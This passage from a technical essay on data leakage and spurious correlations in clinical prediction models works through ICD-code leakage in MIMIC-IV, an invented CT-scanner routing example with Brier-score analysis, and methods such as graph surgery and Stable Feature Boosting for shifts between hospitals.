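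The 2008 pneumonia contest would have broken the timing rule even if the organisers had left no gaps when they deleted codes, because the hospital records contained information that staff had updated after the pneumonia began. Rosset and colleagues describe a sound version in which the organisers would choose a date for each patient, provide everything known up to then, and ask whether pneumonia appeared within a fixed period afterwards. That would have required a date for every record and diagnosis, but the contest data did not include these dates.

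### Diagnosis codes from after discharge

A model breaks the timing rule if it predicts how a hospital stay will end from that stay's diagnosis codes, which staff finalise only after discharge. American hospitals take these codes from the International Classification of Diseases (ICD) and use them mainly for billing.

In *Diagnostic Codes in AI Prediction Models and Label Leakage*, Ramadan and colleagues tested how well such a model would appear to perform. They used MIMIC-IV, a public database of records from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center, with 422,534 admissions of 180,640 patients. The patient died in hospital in 8,417 (2.0%) of these admissions. They trained three standard models to predict these deaths using only diagnostic codes, without vital signs, laboratory results or medications. The AUCs were 0.971, 0.973 and 0.976, higher than those of published models that used the same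 database and many more kinds of input.

The most influential codes explain much of this. In the logistic regression, a code for cardiac arrest multiplied the odds of death by about 220, one for brain death by about 113 and one for palliative care by about 98. The other two models relied heavily on codes for palliative care and for "do not resuscitate" status.

Some of these codes come close to recording the outcome itself. Others can be legitimate inputs, depending on when the model runs. If a patient's heart stops on the fifth day, a model that runs on the first day can't use that event, but one that runs on the sixth day could, if someone had recorded it by then.

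A code for a minor condition can also leak information. The code for a superficial injury to the cornea was the 17th most important input in one model. Ramadan and colleagues suggest that clinicians document such minor problems when a patient is stable and they have time. If that is right, the code is informative partly because it reflects how the stay was going when a clinician recorded it.

The researchers split the admissions by date and removed test patients who also appeared in the training data. This is stricter than a random split, but it didn't expose the leak because the test admissions also included their final codes.

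The study doesn't show how much of the 0.976 is due to leakage. Many codes describe long-standing conditions such as diabetes, which doctors usually know about from earlier visits, and a model can legitimately use these codes to help predict death. The researchers did not train a model limited to codes available on admission for comparison.

To find out how common the practice is, they reviewed 100 prediction studies based on MIMIC-IV or its predecessor, favouring those with the most citations per year. Of the 92 that predicted something about the current admission, 37 (40.2%) used that admission's ICD codes as inputs, which the documentation of both databases warns against. The review covers well-cited studies of one hospital's data, so the figure may not apply to private datasets. It also doesn't show how much each of the 37 models gained from using the codes.

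Keeping only codes flagged as "present on admission" doesn't solve the timing problem, because staff add that flag after they have coded the diagnoses. Ramadan and colleagues recommend using the time when the record system stored a value. If a nurse draws blood at eight o'clock and the result reaches the system at eleven, a model that runs at nine doesn't have it, even though the record gives eight o'clock as the time of the test. Codes from earlier admissions are usually safe, unless the hospital is still revising them in a dispute with an insurer.

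### A hospital name that is blank in use

An input can also fail this criterion because it doesn't exist yet when the model runs. *Right and wrong decisions*, a lesson from a Google Cloud course, describes a made-up model that predicts the probability that a patient has cancer. Its inputs are age, gender, earlier conditions, vital signs, test results and the name of the hospital. The model does very well on held-out data but terribly on new patients.

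The hospital name was informative because some hospitals specialise in cancer. But the model runs before anyone has assigned the patient to a hospital, so the field is blank in use. The software puts the blank in a spare category for words it doesn't recognise and returns a prediction as usual, without reporting an error.

This failure differs from the one at Huyen's hospital B, where the model raised the scores of patients who happened to be on the advanced scanner. A blank field is the same for every patient, so in a simple model that adds up its inputs, it can't change how patients are ranked. The harm is that the model learned to rely less on the test results because the hospital's name was available in training, and its estimated probabilities may now be wrong for everyone.

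A developer with no medical knowledge could find this problem by listing the fields the working system will receive and comparing them with the training data.

The lesson also rejects the name because it has no plausible causal relationship to the label, but this is a much weaker reason. If the same tool ran after patients had arrived at a hospital, the hospital's name would be available and would still help predict cancer, even though it doesn't cause the disease. Rosset and colleagues say that causal associations are always legitimate, and that non-causal ones can be too if they are "legitimately useful for prediction". If only causal associations were allowed, a cancer model would have to ignore most symptoms, since symptoms don't cause the tumour.

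### The patient number again

Rosset and colleagues apply this reasoning to the patient number in the KDD Cup data, where some ranges of numbers contained far more cancer patients than others. The number may show which group a woman belongs to. If she is in that group because she had cancer, the number is a result of the outcome and breaks the timing rule. They think this happened in the contest. If the groups instead come from places where cancer is more or less common, the number would be a legitimate input for a model that serves all those places.

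Even then, they call it awkward to define a population by a range of patient numbers, and would prefer a more direct indicator of whatever makes cancer more common. If one region has older women, for example, the developer can use age. Age would remain informative if the hospital changed its numbering system, and would also distinguish between women within the same region.

The contest data are a harder case than this if the organisers pooled different time periods to get more cancers, as they said. A woman may then have had her number before her mammogram, and it would have been the same at prediction time. The outcome would have affected which women the organisers included, not the number itself, and that selection would have created the link between number and cancer. Someone who only checked when each value entered the system would have missed the problem.

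The same applies to the hypothetical developer who pools clinic and screening patients. Each patient's source was known before the diagnosis. To catch this kind of leak, a team has to ask how the outcome influenced both the selection of records and the values in them.

### The CT scanner in three versions

Whether the CT scanner passes the timing rule depends on when and why the hospital chooses it. The three versions of the invented hospital below each have 1,000 patients, 100 of whom have lung cancer.

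In one version, every patient has a first scan on an ordinary scanner, and the hospital uses scanner X only after a biopsy has confirmed cancer, to see how far the disease has spread. If the developer collects each patient's latest scan, all 100 cancer patients were scanned on X and none of the others were, so the scanner predicts the label perfectly. But the model is supposed to read each patient's first scan, which is never taken on X.

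In another version, doctors choose X when they suspect cancer, as in the original example. The scan, the biopsy and the label follow that choice, in that order. In the last version, the hospital sends patients to whichever machine is free.

| When the hospital uses scanner X | Same value at prediction time? | AUC of the machine alone, in the dataset | AUC of the machine alone, in use at that hospital |
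|---|---|---|---|
| After a confirmed diagnosis | No | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| On suspicion of cancer | Yes | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Whenever it is free | Yes | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The rule correctly excludes the scanner as a predictor when the hospital uses that scanner only after diagnosis. The developer can fix the problem simply by collecting each patient's first scan, after which the scanner no longer predicts the diagnosis.

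When the hospital chooses scanners by availability, the scanner's identity meets this criterion and provides no information about the label on its own. It may still help the model interpret the image, for example by letting it account for the effect of a sharp reconstruction kernel.

The machine also passes the timing test when doctors choose it because they suspect cancer. Using only the first scan does not change this, because that scan was already taken on machine X. As long as the hospital keeps routing patients the same way, the model will score as well in use as it did in testing. But a model that relies on the machine has not detected cancer in the lung. Passing the timing test is therefore necessary but not sufficient for an input to be legitimate.

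One could try to reject the machine under the other half of the rule, since the outcome is not supposed to influence the inputs. That depends on what "the outcome" means. These chains show how cancer can affect the choice of machine:

- After a confirmed diagnosis: cancer → biopsy result → scanner X
- On suspicion: cancer → symptoms → suspicion → scanner X

If the outcome is the confirmed diagnosis, it comes before the machine only in the first chain. If the outcome is the disease itself, it comes before the machine in both chains, but the rule would then also forbid using the tumour's shadow on the scan, as the autism audit's definition does.

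Rosset and colleagues' question about the patient number, whether a woman's group was an outcome of her having cancer, has the same ambiguity. At the invented hospital, 90 of the 170 patients on scanner X did not have cancer. Doctors sent them there because they suspected it, and Rosset and colleagues' rule doesn't cover suspicions.

Their claim that the timing rule guarantees no leakage therefore seems too strong if leakage includes everything a model should not use. The rule guarantees only that the training inputs contain nothing from after the prediction time.

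### Treatments and notes from before the label

Treatment records also reveal what doctors suspect. *Why do probabilistic clinical models fail to transport between sites* points out that a leak can come from data recorded before anyone knows the label, such as when a doctor starts antibiotics for suspected sepsis. A sepsis tool from Epic, a large supplier of hospital software, used antibiotics as an input, according to *REFORMS* (2023), a set of reporting standards for machine-learning research.

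Suppose a doctor orders antibiotics at ten, a sepsis prediction tool runs at noon and staff record sepsis at two. The order is available in time and nobody changes it afterwards, but it exists because the doctor had begun to suspect an infection. Time stamps can't distinguish the order from a fever recorded at ten, which would also be an early sign of sepsis but would come from the patient's illness rather than the doctor's response to it.

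Ye and colleagues' model for predicting high blood pressure has a similar problem. It was built to predict who would develop the condition within the next year, and it did very well on unseen data from the following year. In *Data Leakage in Health Outcomes Prediction With Machine Learning*, Chiavegatto Filho, Batista and dos Santos (2021) argued that the study had a major flaw because the model's inputs included drugs that lower blood pressure.

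The drug record may well be older than the recorded diagnosis. But someone who already takes these drugs has probably had the condition for a while, even if the code first appears in the records the following year. The label then has the wrong date. The timing rule assumes that the outcome lies in the future at prediction time, and a team that takes the first code as the onset of the disease may be wrong about that. (Some of these drugs also treat other illnesses, so the input is not a perfect giveaway.)

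Doctors' notes are harder to check because a single sentence can record a decision. *From Sentiment to Signal*, an article on predicting intensive care outcomes from the language of notes, argues that mentions of comfort care, limits on treatment and family meetings follow from "a decision already taken" rather than predict death. It recommends verifying that every note was written before the prediction time, auditing the notes for such language, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 and 48 hours of each stay. The article acknowledges that leaving out those hours may also remove the warning signs that researchers are looking for in patients who die.

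Outside medicine, DataEval describes images from military or sensor systems with aiming marks and range readings drawn over the scene. These marks tend to appear after an operator has fixed on a target. A model that uses the marks to find targets therefore depends on the operator, much as the lung model depends on the doctor who chose the scanner. The marks are in the image from the start, so they meet the timing requirement as long as the model receives images from that display.

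### What the rule leaves to judgement

Two later frameworks accept that timing can't settle every case. *A framework for understanding label leakage in machine learning for health care* (2023), by Davis, Matheny, Balu and Sendak, argues that the common advice to follow a "no time machine rule" isn't nuanced enough for clinical models. Davis and colleagues use "label leakage" for any contamination of the inputs with information about the outcome, and give examples of both appropriate and inappropriate leakage. Inputs they call appropriate leaks would count as legitimate features under a definition that limits leakage to information the model should not use.

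They propose to look at the cadence, perspective and applicability of a model's predictions. These seem to mean how often the model predicts, whether it looks ahead or identifies something that has already happened, and which patients it is for. The antibiotic order shows why each could matter. A sepsis model that runs once, on arrival, will have few such orders in its input, but it will have many if it runs every hour. A model that counts past sepsis cases in old records can use the antibiotics and even the final diagnosis codes, because its prediction time is after discharge. If a hospital uses an alarm only for patients who haven't been treated yet, the antibiotic field is always empty and can't help.

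These considerations help a team decide what to ask, but clinicians and developers still have to weigh the answers. The framework's recommendations are meant for both groups and refer to leakage "tradeoffs", which suggests that some inputs will have both benefits and drawbacks rather than being clearly acceptable or unacceptable.

In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) split two of their three main categories of leakage into seven subtypes. They do not subdivide the third, illegitimate features, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate requires knowledge of the field and depends on the problem.

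They use the blood pressure study as their example and give two reasons for rejecting the drugs as an input. The first is about timing, because the model would not have this information for a new patient. The second is that the prediction would be trivial if the model did have it. This second reason doesn't depend on timing and is more important here, since many new patients can tell a doctor what they take.

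Kapoor and Narayanan also count it as leakage when the data don't match the population that the researchers make claims about. This covers the combined dataset, which a check of time stamps would miss. If the developer using that dataset claims that her model works for women in screening, she has tested it on the wrong population, even though every input was available in time.

Researchers still disagree about whether inputs that help define the label count as leakage. *Label leakage unmasked*, the autism audit, says they do. *Validity problems in clinical machine learning by indirect data labeling* (2023) treats this as a separate problem. Doctors diagnose some illnesses by an agreed definition based on measurements, and the article considers those measurements legitimate inputs. In its view, the problem is using them both as inputs and, indirectly, in the label. If "fever" means a temperature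 of at least 38°C, a model that receives the temperature will only relearn that definition. The model's score would be unreliable by either account, so the two articles differ mostly in what they call the fault. Either way, the measurements meet the timing part of this criterion.

This rule leaves much to judgement, so the people applying it need good information. Kapoor and Narayanan propose "model info sheets", in which researchers have to argue precisely why their results don't suffer from leakage. Ramadan and colleagues recommend that each article include a short statement that names the source and timing of every class of input and explains how these fit the model's intended use. REFORMS warns that the more inputs a model has, the more likely it is that at least one is illegitimate and the harder it becomes to examine them all.

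The name of scanner X enters the file during the scan, before the model runs. If a statement covered only this timing, a radiologist would have no reason to object. The statement would also need to include the fact that doctors choose this scanner when they suspect cancer. The developer can learn this only by asking the people who book the scans.

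## Second criterion: the correlation holds where the model is used

A correlation meets the second criterion if it holds, at about the strength the model learned, among the patients the model will be used on. Even when the scanner's identity is available in time for the prediction, the model can go wrong if its next patients are sent to that scanner for other reasons. The staff who book scans at hospital A may also know how long doctors will probably keep sending patients with suspected cancer to scanner X, and whether other hospitals do the same.

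### Two routes from the disease to the image

In a causal diagram, an arrow means that one thing influences the next. At hospital A, lung cancer affects the CT image by two routes:

- cancer → tumour in the lung → shadow on the image
- cancer → symptoms → doctor's suspicion → scanner X → texture of the image

The first route depends on biology and physics, which are much the same everywhere. The second includes a step from suspicion to scanner X, which exists only because hospital A owns two kinds of machine and usually chooses between them based on that suspicion. Hospital B assigns machines at random, so the step is missing there.

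*Preventing Failures Due to Dataset Shift* (Subbaswamy, Schulam and Saria, 2018) marks such steps on the diagram with a square that points to whatever may differ between sites. Its example is a tool that diagnoses lung cancer from chest pain and aspirin use. In every hospital, lung cancer causes chest pain and aspirin relieves it. But doctors also prescribe aspirin to smokers because of their risk of heart disease, and smokers get more lung cancer. How strongly aspirin predicts cancer therefore depends on local prescribing, so the square points to aspirin. At hospital A, the square would point to the scanner.

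Suppose a certain shadow appears on the images of 80% of patients with cancer and 10% of the others. At hospital A, scanner X was used for the same percentages of the two groups, so either the shadow or scanner X multiplies the odds of cancer by 8. At hospital B, the shadow still multiplies the odds by 8, but scanner X doesn't change them.

The chance that a patient with the shadow has cancer can still change with prevalence. It is 47% where 10% of patients have cancer, but 7.5% in a screening programme where 1% do. A hospital that knows its prevalence can correct for this with Bayes' rule. To correct for the scanner, it would also have to know how it assigns patients to scanners.

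The first route isn't perfectly stable either, because screening finds smaller tumours than a specialist clinic sees, and the reconstruction kernel affects how a tumour looks. But it is usually much more stable than the second route.

Pooling needs a different diagram. *Causality matters in medical imaging* distinguishes dataset shift, in which outside factors such as inconsistent acquisition make the training and test data differ, from sample selection bias. A changed routing rule causes dataset shift. A developer who adds clinic patients to get more cancers creates selection bias:

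- cancer → inclusion in the dataset ← source of the record

The strength of this link in the dataset may not match its strength in any real group of patients. Asking whether a hospital will keep its booking policy doesn't help with this kind of leak.

### What can break the link

Moving the model to another hospital can break the link between scanner and cancer, but so can changes at hospital A. The hospital might buy a second scanner X and then have room to scan patients nobody suspects of having cancer. It might use X for a new screening programme, or let the booking system assign patients to whichever slot is free. *Artificial Intelligence in Cardiac Surgery and Surgical Training*, a review, warns that a model's inputs may encode referral pathways, and that performance can fall when the device, the imaging protocol or the clinical pathway changes.

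The change may even happen outside the hospital. *Counterfactual Normalization* (Subbaswamy and Saria, 2018) describes a hospital that rarely sees patients with a chronic condition unless they have meningitis, because a nearby care centre provides their ordinary care. In the hospital's records, the chronic condition would seem to predict meningitis. If the centre closed, these patients would start coming to the hospital for that care, and the link would weaken.

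### The price of relying on the scanner

At hospital B, the AUC of the scanner alone is 0.50, which shows that the scanner no longer helps to rank patients. It doesn't show how much harm the wrong probabilities do. For that, a team can use the *Brier score*, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and what happened (1 for cancer, 0 for no cancer). Lower is better. Always predicting 10% at a hospital where 10% of patients have cancer gives

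0.1 × 0.9² + 0.9 × 0.1² = 0.090

In the example with 1,000 patients, the scanner rule predicts 47.1% for patients on X and 2.4% for everyone else. At hospital A, its Brier score is

(80 × 0.529² + 90 × 0.471² + 20 × 0.976² + 810 × 0.024²) / 1,000 = 0.062

If hospital B sends the same share of its patients to X but chooses them at random, 17 of its 100 cancer patients and 153 of the other 900 go there. The same calculation then gives 0.118. The other 83 cancer patients at B get an estimate of only 2.4%.

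So the scanner improves the score by 0.028 at A and worsens it by 0.028 at B. The two figures are equal for a reason. Write *p* for the prediction and *y* for the outcome. Both average 0.10 at either hospital, so

Brier score = Var(*y*) + Var(*p*) − 2 Cov(*p*, *y*)

The variance of the outcomes is 0.090 and the variance of the predictions is 0.028. At A, each prediction equals the true share of cancer patients on that machine, so the covariance equals the variance of the predictions and the score is 0.090 − 0.028. At B, the predictions are unrelated to the outcomes, so the covariance is zero and the score is 0.090 + 0.028.

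Now suppose the routing holds for a share *q* of the patients the model serves, and the rest reach X at random. The average score is

0.090 + 0.028 × (1 − 2*q*)

This is below 0.090 only if *q* is more than one half. A developer who expects the routing to hold for fewer than half of the patients would do better to ignore the scanner and predict 10% for everyone. *q* can also be a share of time. If the routing rule lasts for eight months and the hospital uses the model for two years, *q* is one third.

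The result assumes that prevalence and the share of patients on X are the same everywhere, and that the model can't tell where a patient is. If the share on X changes, the loss can be much larger than 0.028:

| What the hospital does with scanner X | Brier score of the scanner rule |
|---|---|
| Sends suspected cancers there, as at A | 0.062 |
| Sends 17% of patients there at random | 0.118 |
| Sends 17% there, none of whom have cancer | 0.133 |
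| Sends 50% there at random | 0.162 |
| Replaces every other machine with an X | 0.227 |

In the last row, the rule gives every patient a 47% chance of cancer. The rule's AUC is 0.50, as in the other two random cases, so a team that monitored only the AUC would not see the difference.

The "more than half" rule also assumes that the model uses the clue at full strength. A developer who knows *q* can weaken it by moving each prediction towards 10%:

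new prediction = 0.10 + *q* × (*p* − 0.10)

With *q* at one half, the prediction is 29% for patients on X and 6% for the others. The average score becomes 0.090 − 0.028*q*², which is always an improvement, but a small one when *q* is small. A model would learn roughly these weaker predictions if its training data contained the right mix of hospitals. A model given each patient's hospital could do better still by using the scanner only where the routing holds.

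| Share of patients for whom routing holds | Clue at full strength | Clue weakened to match | Clue used only where it holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.107 | 0.089 | 0.084 |
| 50% | 0.090 | 0.083 | 0.076 |
| 80% | 0.073 | 0.072 | 0.067 |

Researchers disagree about whether to aim for the last column. Some would drop the scanner clue because a developer seldom knows *q* in advance. Others think a model can learn the local routing after deployment.

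### Keeping only what is stable

Subbaswamy and colleagues take the first position. They argue that the model should use only the parts of the process that stay the same, because a developer doesn't know what policies the next hospital will have.

The simplest way to do this is to drop every input that depends on local policy, but that can leave no inputs. In the aspirin example, the developer would have to drop both aspirin use and chest pain, because aspirin relieves pain, so the amount of pain patients report also depends on local prescribing.

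Subbaswamy and colleagues therefore propose a "graph surgery estimator", which cuts the arrows leading into aspirin and keeps those leading out of it. It predicts as if somebody had assigned aspirin to each patient without regard to smoking, which the notation do(aspirin) expresses:

P(cancer | pain, do(aspirin)) ∝ P(cancer) × P(pain | cancer, aspirin)

The model may use aspirin to interpret the pain, but not as evidence that the patient smokes. The equivalent for the CT scan would be P(cancer) × P(image | cancer, scanner), which lets the model use the scanner to interpret the image without treating the choice of scanner as evidence of cancer.

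In an invented example, scanner X sharpens edges, so a ragged outline is visible in 80% of its patients with cancer and 20% of those without. On the other machines, the figures are 40% and 5%. A ragged outline therefore multiplies the odds of cancer by 4 on X and by 8 elsewhere. Starting from a prevalence of 10%, the surgery estimator gives a patient with a ragged outline a 31% chance of cancer on X and 47% on another machine. A model that also counts the choice of scanner as evidence gives 78% on X and 16% elsewhere. At hospital B, the surgery estimator's figures are right and the other model's are badly wrong.

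To use this method, the team must separate the machine's effect on the image from doctors' choices about which patients to scan on it. This is hard if doctors choose machine X because an earlier X-ray showed a large tumour. Images from machine X will then contain larger tumours, and the team might mistake part of this difference for an effect of the machine.

In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) define invariance for individual predictions. A model is *counterfactually invariant* to the scanner if it would have given the same answer had the patient been scanned on another machine, with everything else unchanged. Hospitals rarely scan the same patient on two machines, so the researchers derive a consequence that a team can check in ordinary data. When the disease causes the image, and disease and scanner are related only through a common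 cause or through the selection of patients, an invariant model's scores have the same distribution on every scanner among patients with cancer, and likewise among patients without it.

They prove that the invariant model with the lowest error at the training site also has the lowest error of all invariant models at any site where only the spurious link differs. Like the Brier calculation, this assumes equal prevalence.

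In one of their text experiments, they trained models on Amazon reviews in which the label was linked to whether the review was positive, then tested them on reviews where the link was weaker or reversed. The accuracy of ordinary models fell sharply. Models trained towards invariance lost much less accuracy, but did somewhat worse on reviews like those in the training data because they no longer used the link. Ignoring the scanner in the Brier example involves the same trade-off.

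Routing fits their theory imperfectly. If doctors at hospital A send the largest tumours to X, even a model that never uses the scanner will fail the check on score distributions, just as it can fail the comparison within scanners. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge more generally that their procedure discards more information than necessary when the legitimate part of the input is itself related to the nuisance.

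They also show that an invariant model is not always best, even for the worst-case site, because it may exclude information that would be useful at every site. *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness in Health* makes a similar objection for medicine, where a variable that differs between sites is often causally related to the outcome. Age varies between hospitals, for example, but a cancer model that ignored it would be worse at all of them. The objection is weaker for the scanner, because the choice of machine doesn't cause cancer.

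### Relearning the clue at each hospital

Eastwood and colleagues (2023) agree that a model should not carry an unstable clue unchanged from one site to the next, but in *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* they argue for adapting the clue rather than discarding it. Their method, Stable Feature Boosting, uses the stable evidence to estimate how the unstable clue relates to the diagnosis at the new site, without using any diagnoses from there.

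At a new hospital, this would work as follows. A model that looks only at the lung gives each patient a probability of cancer, and the method uses these probabilities as provisional labels. It then checks how often patients on each scanner get the label "cancer". The labels contain mistakes, so it corrects the result:

share with cancer = (share labelled "cancer" − *f*) / (*t* − *f*)

Here *t* is the share of cancer patients that the lung model labels "cancer", and *f* is the share of other patients it labels that way. If the lung model's probabilities are accurate, the method can estimate both from the probabilities alone.

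Suppose *t* is 55% and *f* is 5%. At a hospital that routes patients the way hospital A does, 28.5% of the patients on X get the label "cancer", and the formula gives (0.285 − 0.05)/0.50, or 47%, which is the true share. At hospital B, 10% of the patients on X get the label. The formula then gives 10%, the same as for everyone else, and the method learns to ignore the scanner.

Finally, the method adds the log odds of cancer given the lung to the log odds given the scanner, then subtracts the log odds of the overall prevalence. A patient whose chance of cancer is 30% when estimated from the lung alone gets a combined estimate of 77% on scanner X at hospital A, 9% on another machine there, and 30% on any machine at hospital B.

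Eastwood and colleagues tested this on coloured pictures of handwritten digits, where the task was to tell low digits from high ones. Shape gave the right label 75% of the time. Colour predicted the label better than shape in training, but its correlation with the label reversed in the test.

| Method | Test accuracy |
|---|---|
| Standard training | 27.9% |
| A method that learns to use only the shape | 69.7% |
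| Stable Feature Boosting | 88.1% |
| Training on correctly labelled test-site data | 89.9% |

The new method came close to the best possible result without labels from the test site. However, the researchers chose some of its settings based on test performance, as others have done on this dataset, and they call this "far from ideal".

The method helped much less on medical images. On Camelyon17, a set of tissue images from five hospitals, it recognised tumours with 90.3% accuracy at the test hospital, compared with 90.2% for standard training. The researchers point out that their method can help only where standard training has relied on something unstable and performed worse as a result, which apparently had not happened here. Earlier work had reported about 70% accuracy for standard training on the same task. Eastwood and colleagues raised that by about 20 points only by lowering the learning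 rate and stopping training sooner.

The theory requires that, among patients with the same diagnosis, the lung evidence and the scanner are unrelated. Routing on suspicion is likely to violate this, because doctors send harmless nodules that look suspicious to X, and the lung model is also more likely to label these nodules "cancer". The method then counts the same suspicious appearance twice, once from the image and once through the scanner. Suppose the model labels 15% of the healthy patients on X "cancer", but still 5% of healthy patients overall. Then 34% of the patients on X get the label, and the formula puts the share with cancer at 58% instead of 47%.

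The method can still work when this requirement isn't met. In one artificial dataset that violated it, the method reached 88.6%, up from 74.9% before it adapted to the new site. But the researchers can't yet say which weaker condition would be enough.

A hospital with its own biopsy results doesn't need this method for a clue as simple as the scanner, because it can count the cancers on each machine. With 170 patients on X, the 47% has a margin of error of about 7.5 percentage points. But diagnoses may take months to arrive, and the routing of patients to scanners may have changed since they were counted.

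Letting a model use the scanner identifier therefore seems defensible at a hospital that builds its own model, sees its own diagnoses and knows when its booking rules change. A company that sells one model to many hospitals usually has none of these advantages, so the stable approach is safer.

### Chest X-ray models away from home

Zech and colleagues' pneumonia models scored higher at their training hospitals and lower in Indiana when the training hospitals' pneumonia rates differed, which supports requiring the correlation to be stable. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) provides a larger test, though of age, sex and race rather than scanners. Its 2023 preprint, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild*, describes 3,456 models trained on chest X-rays from Boston. The researchers tested these models on five other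 collections, from California, Maryland, Spain and Vietnam.

In this study, a model is "locally optimal" if, on data from where it was trained, no other model is fairer at the same level of performance. Fairness means that the model misses disease about equally often in different groups of patients. Many of these models were trained with methods that suppress demographic shortcuts. The term therefore doesn't refer to models that exploit a local shortcut for higher accuracy, and the study doesn't show that such models perform best where they were trained and fail elsewhere.

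A repair that works where a model was developed may not hold elsewhere. Models with a higher overall AUC in Boston also tended to have a higher one at other sites, although this concerns only their ranking, and all of them could still have lost accuracy. Fairness was much less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of disease and patient group, the models that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in three more the relationship was only weakly positive.

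Yang and colleagues trained a model on the California data to recognise X-rays with no disease. On that data, it wrongly cleared sick women and sick men at almost the same rate. On the Boston data, the rate rose by 3.9 percentage points for women and 0.8 for men, a gap that the developer could not have seen in the California data.

The researchers then asked how a developer with data from only one site should choose a model. On average, choosing the model that encoded the patient's group most weakly led to smaller fairness gaps at other sites than choosing the model that was fairest at the original site. This supports removing unstable information rather than only balancing its effects. By analogy, a model that hospital A has tuned to make equal errors on its own scanners could make unequal errors on hospital B's. The analogy is limited because race and sex can be related to disease through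 biology or living conditions. Yang and colleagues say that a model should not ignore sex when sex is a cause of the disease, as in breast cancer.

### When the equipment changes

Reports from hospitals show that models do perform worse with new equipment and at new sites, but they rarely isolate the cause. *Artificial Intelligence in the Detection, Characterization, and Management of Renal Masses*, a review of research on kidney tumours, describes an MRI model by Cui and colleagues that did worse on scanners from other manufacturers than on those from GE. Either lost routing information or unfamiliar image quality could explain this.

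Google's mammography system had a similar problem in British breast screening. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports a retrospective study of 115,973 mammograms from five screening services, in which the system found more cancers than the first human reader. The team then ran it on 9,266 new cases at 12 sites, without letting it affect patients' care, and had to recalibrate the threshold for flagging a case because the data had shifted. A shift like this can come from machines, software or patients. A single new threshold changes how many women the system flags but not how it ranks them, so it would not repair a model that had learned to rank women by machine.

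A hospital could separate these explanations by changing one thing at a time. If it keeps its scanners but assigns patients to them at random, the images look the same as before and only the routing clue disappears. A fall in the model's overall AUC, with little change in its AUC within each scanner, would then point to the shortcut. If the hospital instead replaces a scanner but sends the same kind of patient to the new one, the image quality and the scanner's trace change together, so the cause of a fall in performance is much harder to identify.

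## Third criterion: useful to the decision and true to the claim

The hardest case is a scanner that meets both earlier criteria. Before the model runs, staff at the invented hospital A know which machine took the scan. Suppose the hospital will keep sending patients with suspected cancer to scanner X for years, and nobody will use the model anywhere else. A patient scanned on X then has a 47% chance of cancer, and a model that uses the scanner's identity gives better probabilities than one that ignores it.

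Information about the scanner may still add nothing for the radiologist who receives the model's score. Doctors chose the scanner because of what they suspected, and she has usually read about that suspicion on the request form. The score reflects the same suspicion but looks like an independent finding. The third criterion is therefore that an input should add something to the decision and support what people take the model's output to mean.

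### Counting the same suspicion twice

At hospital A, being scanned on X multiplies the odds of cancer by 8, from 1 to 9 (10%) to 8 to 9 (47%). If the radiologist thinks the 47% is based on the image, she may raise it again because the request form mentions suspected cancer. The odds are then multiplied by 8 a second time, giving 64 to 9, or 88%.

For patients on the other machines, the error makes the odds too low. Not being scanned on X multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, and she may also apply that factor twice.

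| | Scanner X | Other scanners |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 170 | 830 |
| True chance of cancer | 47% | 2.4% |
| Chance with the suspicion counted twice | 88% | 0.5% |
| Actual cancers | 80 | 20 |
| Cancers she would expect | 149 | 4 or 5 |

Whether the scanner adds anything for her depends on its likelihood ratio among patients with the same request form:

P(scanner X | cancer, form) / P(scanner X | no cancer, form)

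If a clerk chooses the scanner from the form alone, this ratio is 1. Two patients with identical forms are equally likely to go to X, even if only one has cancer, so a radiologist who has read the form should ignore which scanner was used. If the doctor phones to ask for X because of something that isn't on the form, the ratio is above 1 and the choice of scanner adds information.

So the model with the higher AUC can be less useful to the radiologist, and a hospital that chooses by AUC alone can buy the wrong one. The mixed model from the first example, which combined some skill at reading lungs with the scanner clue, had an AUC of 0.90 at hospital A. A model that reads lungs equally well without using the scanner clue would have an AUC of about 0.70. The radiologist can combine that model's score with the doctor's suspicion without counting the suspicion twice. She can't do this with the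 mixed model because she can't tell how much of its score already reflects the suspicion.

### "High risk" and "this image shows cancer"

A high score can mean "this patient is at high risk" or "this image shows cancer". The first is a claim that many patients like this one have the disease. Anything known about the patient can support it, including the choice of scanner.

The second is a claim about what is in the picture. The scanner can never support that claim, however well it predicts cancer, because images from X have the same texture for the 90 patients without cancer as for the 80 with it.

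A developer can support a claim about anatomy with a test that makes other routes to the label useless. The Adelaide hip fracture model, for example, kept its AUC of 0.99 on matched patients. Toufah and colleagues are therefore a little too strict when they write that a result on medical images is a statement about anatomy only if there is no other way to obtain the label. But a claim about anatomy does need a different figure from a claim about identifying patients at risk. For the mixed model at hospital A, the within-scanner AUC of 0.70 is the evidence that it can detect cancer in the images. The 0.90 describes how well it identifies patients at risk, and the hospital should compare it with the 0.85 from the doctors' suspicion alone.

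The difference affects what happens to the patient. A high risk of cancer may justify an earlier appointment or another test. If the radiologist reads in the model's report that the image shows cancer, she will look for a tumour, and she may send the patient for a biopsy of a harmless spot because she trusts the score.

Researchers made a similar mistake when they attributed an apparent 24-hour rhythm in critically ill patients' glucose levels to the body clock. According to *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* (2024), later work showed that at least part of the pattern arose because staff took more samples from sicker patients.

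### What the hour of a blood test predicts

Signals from the way hospitals work can predict outcomes better than the measurements themselves. In *Biases in electronic health record data*, Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018) studied 669,452 patients whom two large Boston hospitals treated within one year. They used 272 kinds of laboratory test to predict whether each patient would be alive three years later. All the models included age, sex and race. Some added the test result, and others added only the test's timing, meaning the hour, the day of the week and the time since the patient last had the same test, if ever.

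For 233 of the 272 tests, whether a doctor ordered the test at all was related to survival. For 211 of these, patients who had the test were more likely to die than others of the same age, sex and race. The remaining 22 included cholesterol tests, which doctors often order at routine check-ups.

White blood cell counts show how strong the effect of timing can be. An abnormal count can be a sign of infection, leukaemia or another illness.

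| Result | When staff did the test | Alive after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 am | 85.4% |
| Too high | 4 pm | 91.4% |
| Too low | 4 pm | 93.0% |
| Normal | Less than a day after the last one | 78.9% |
| Too high | At least a year after the last one | 95.3% |
| Too low | At least a year after the last one | 97.4% |

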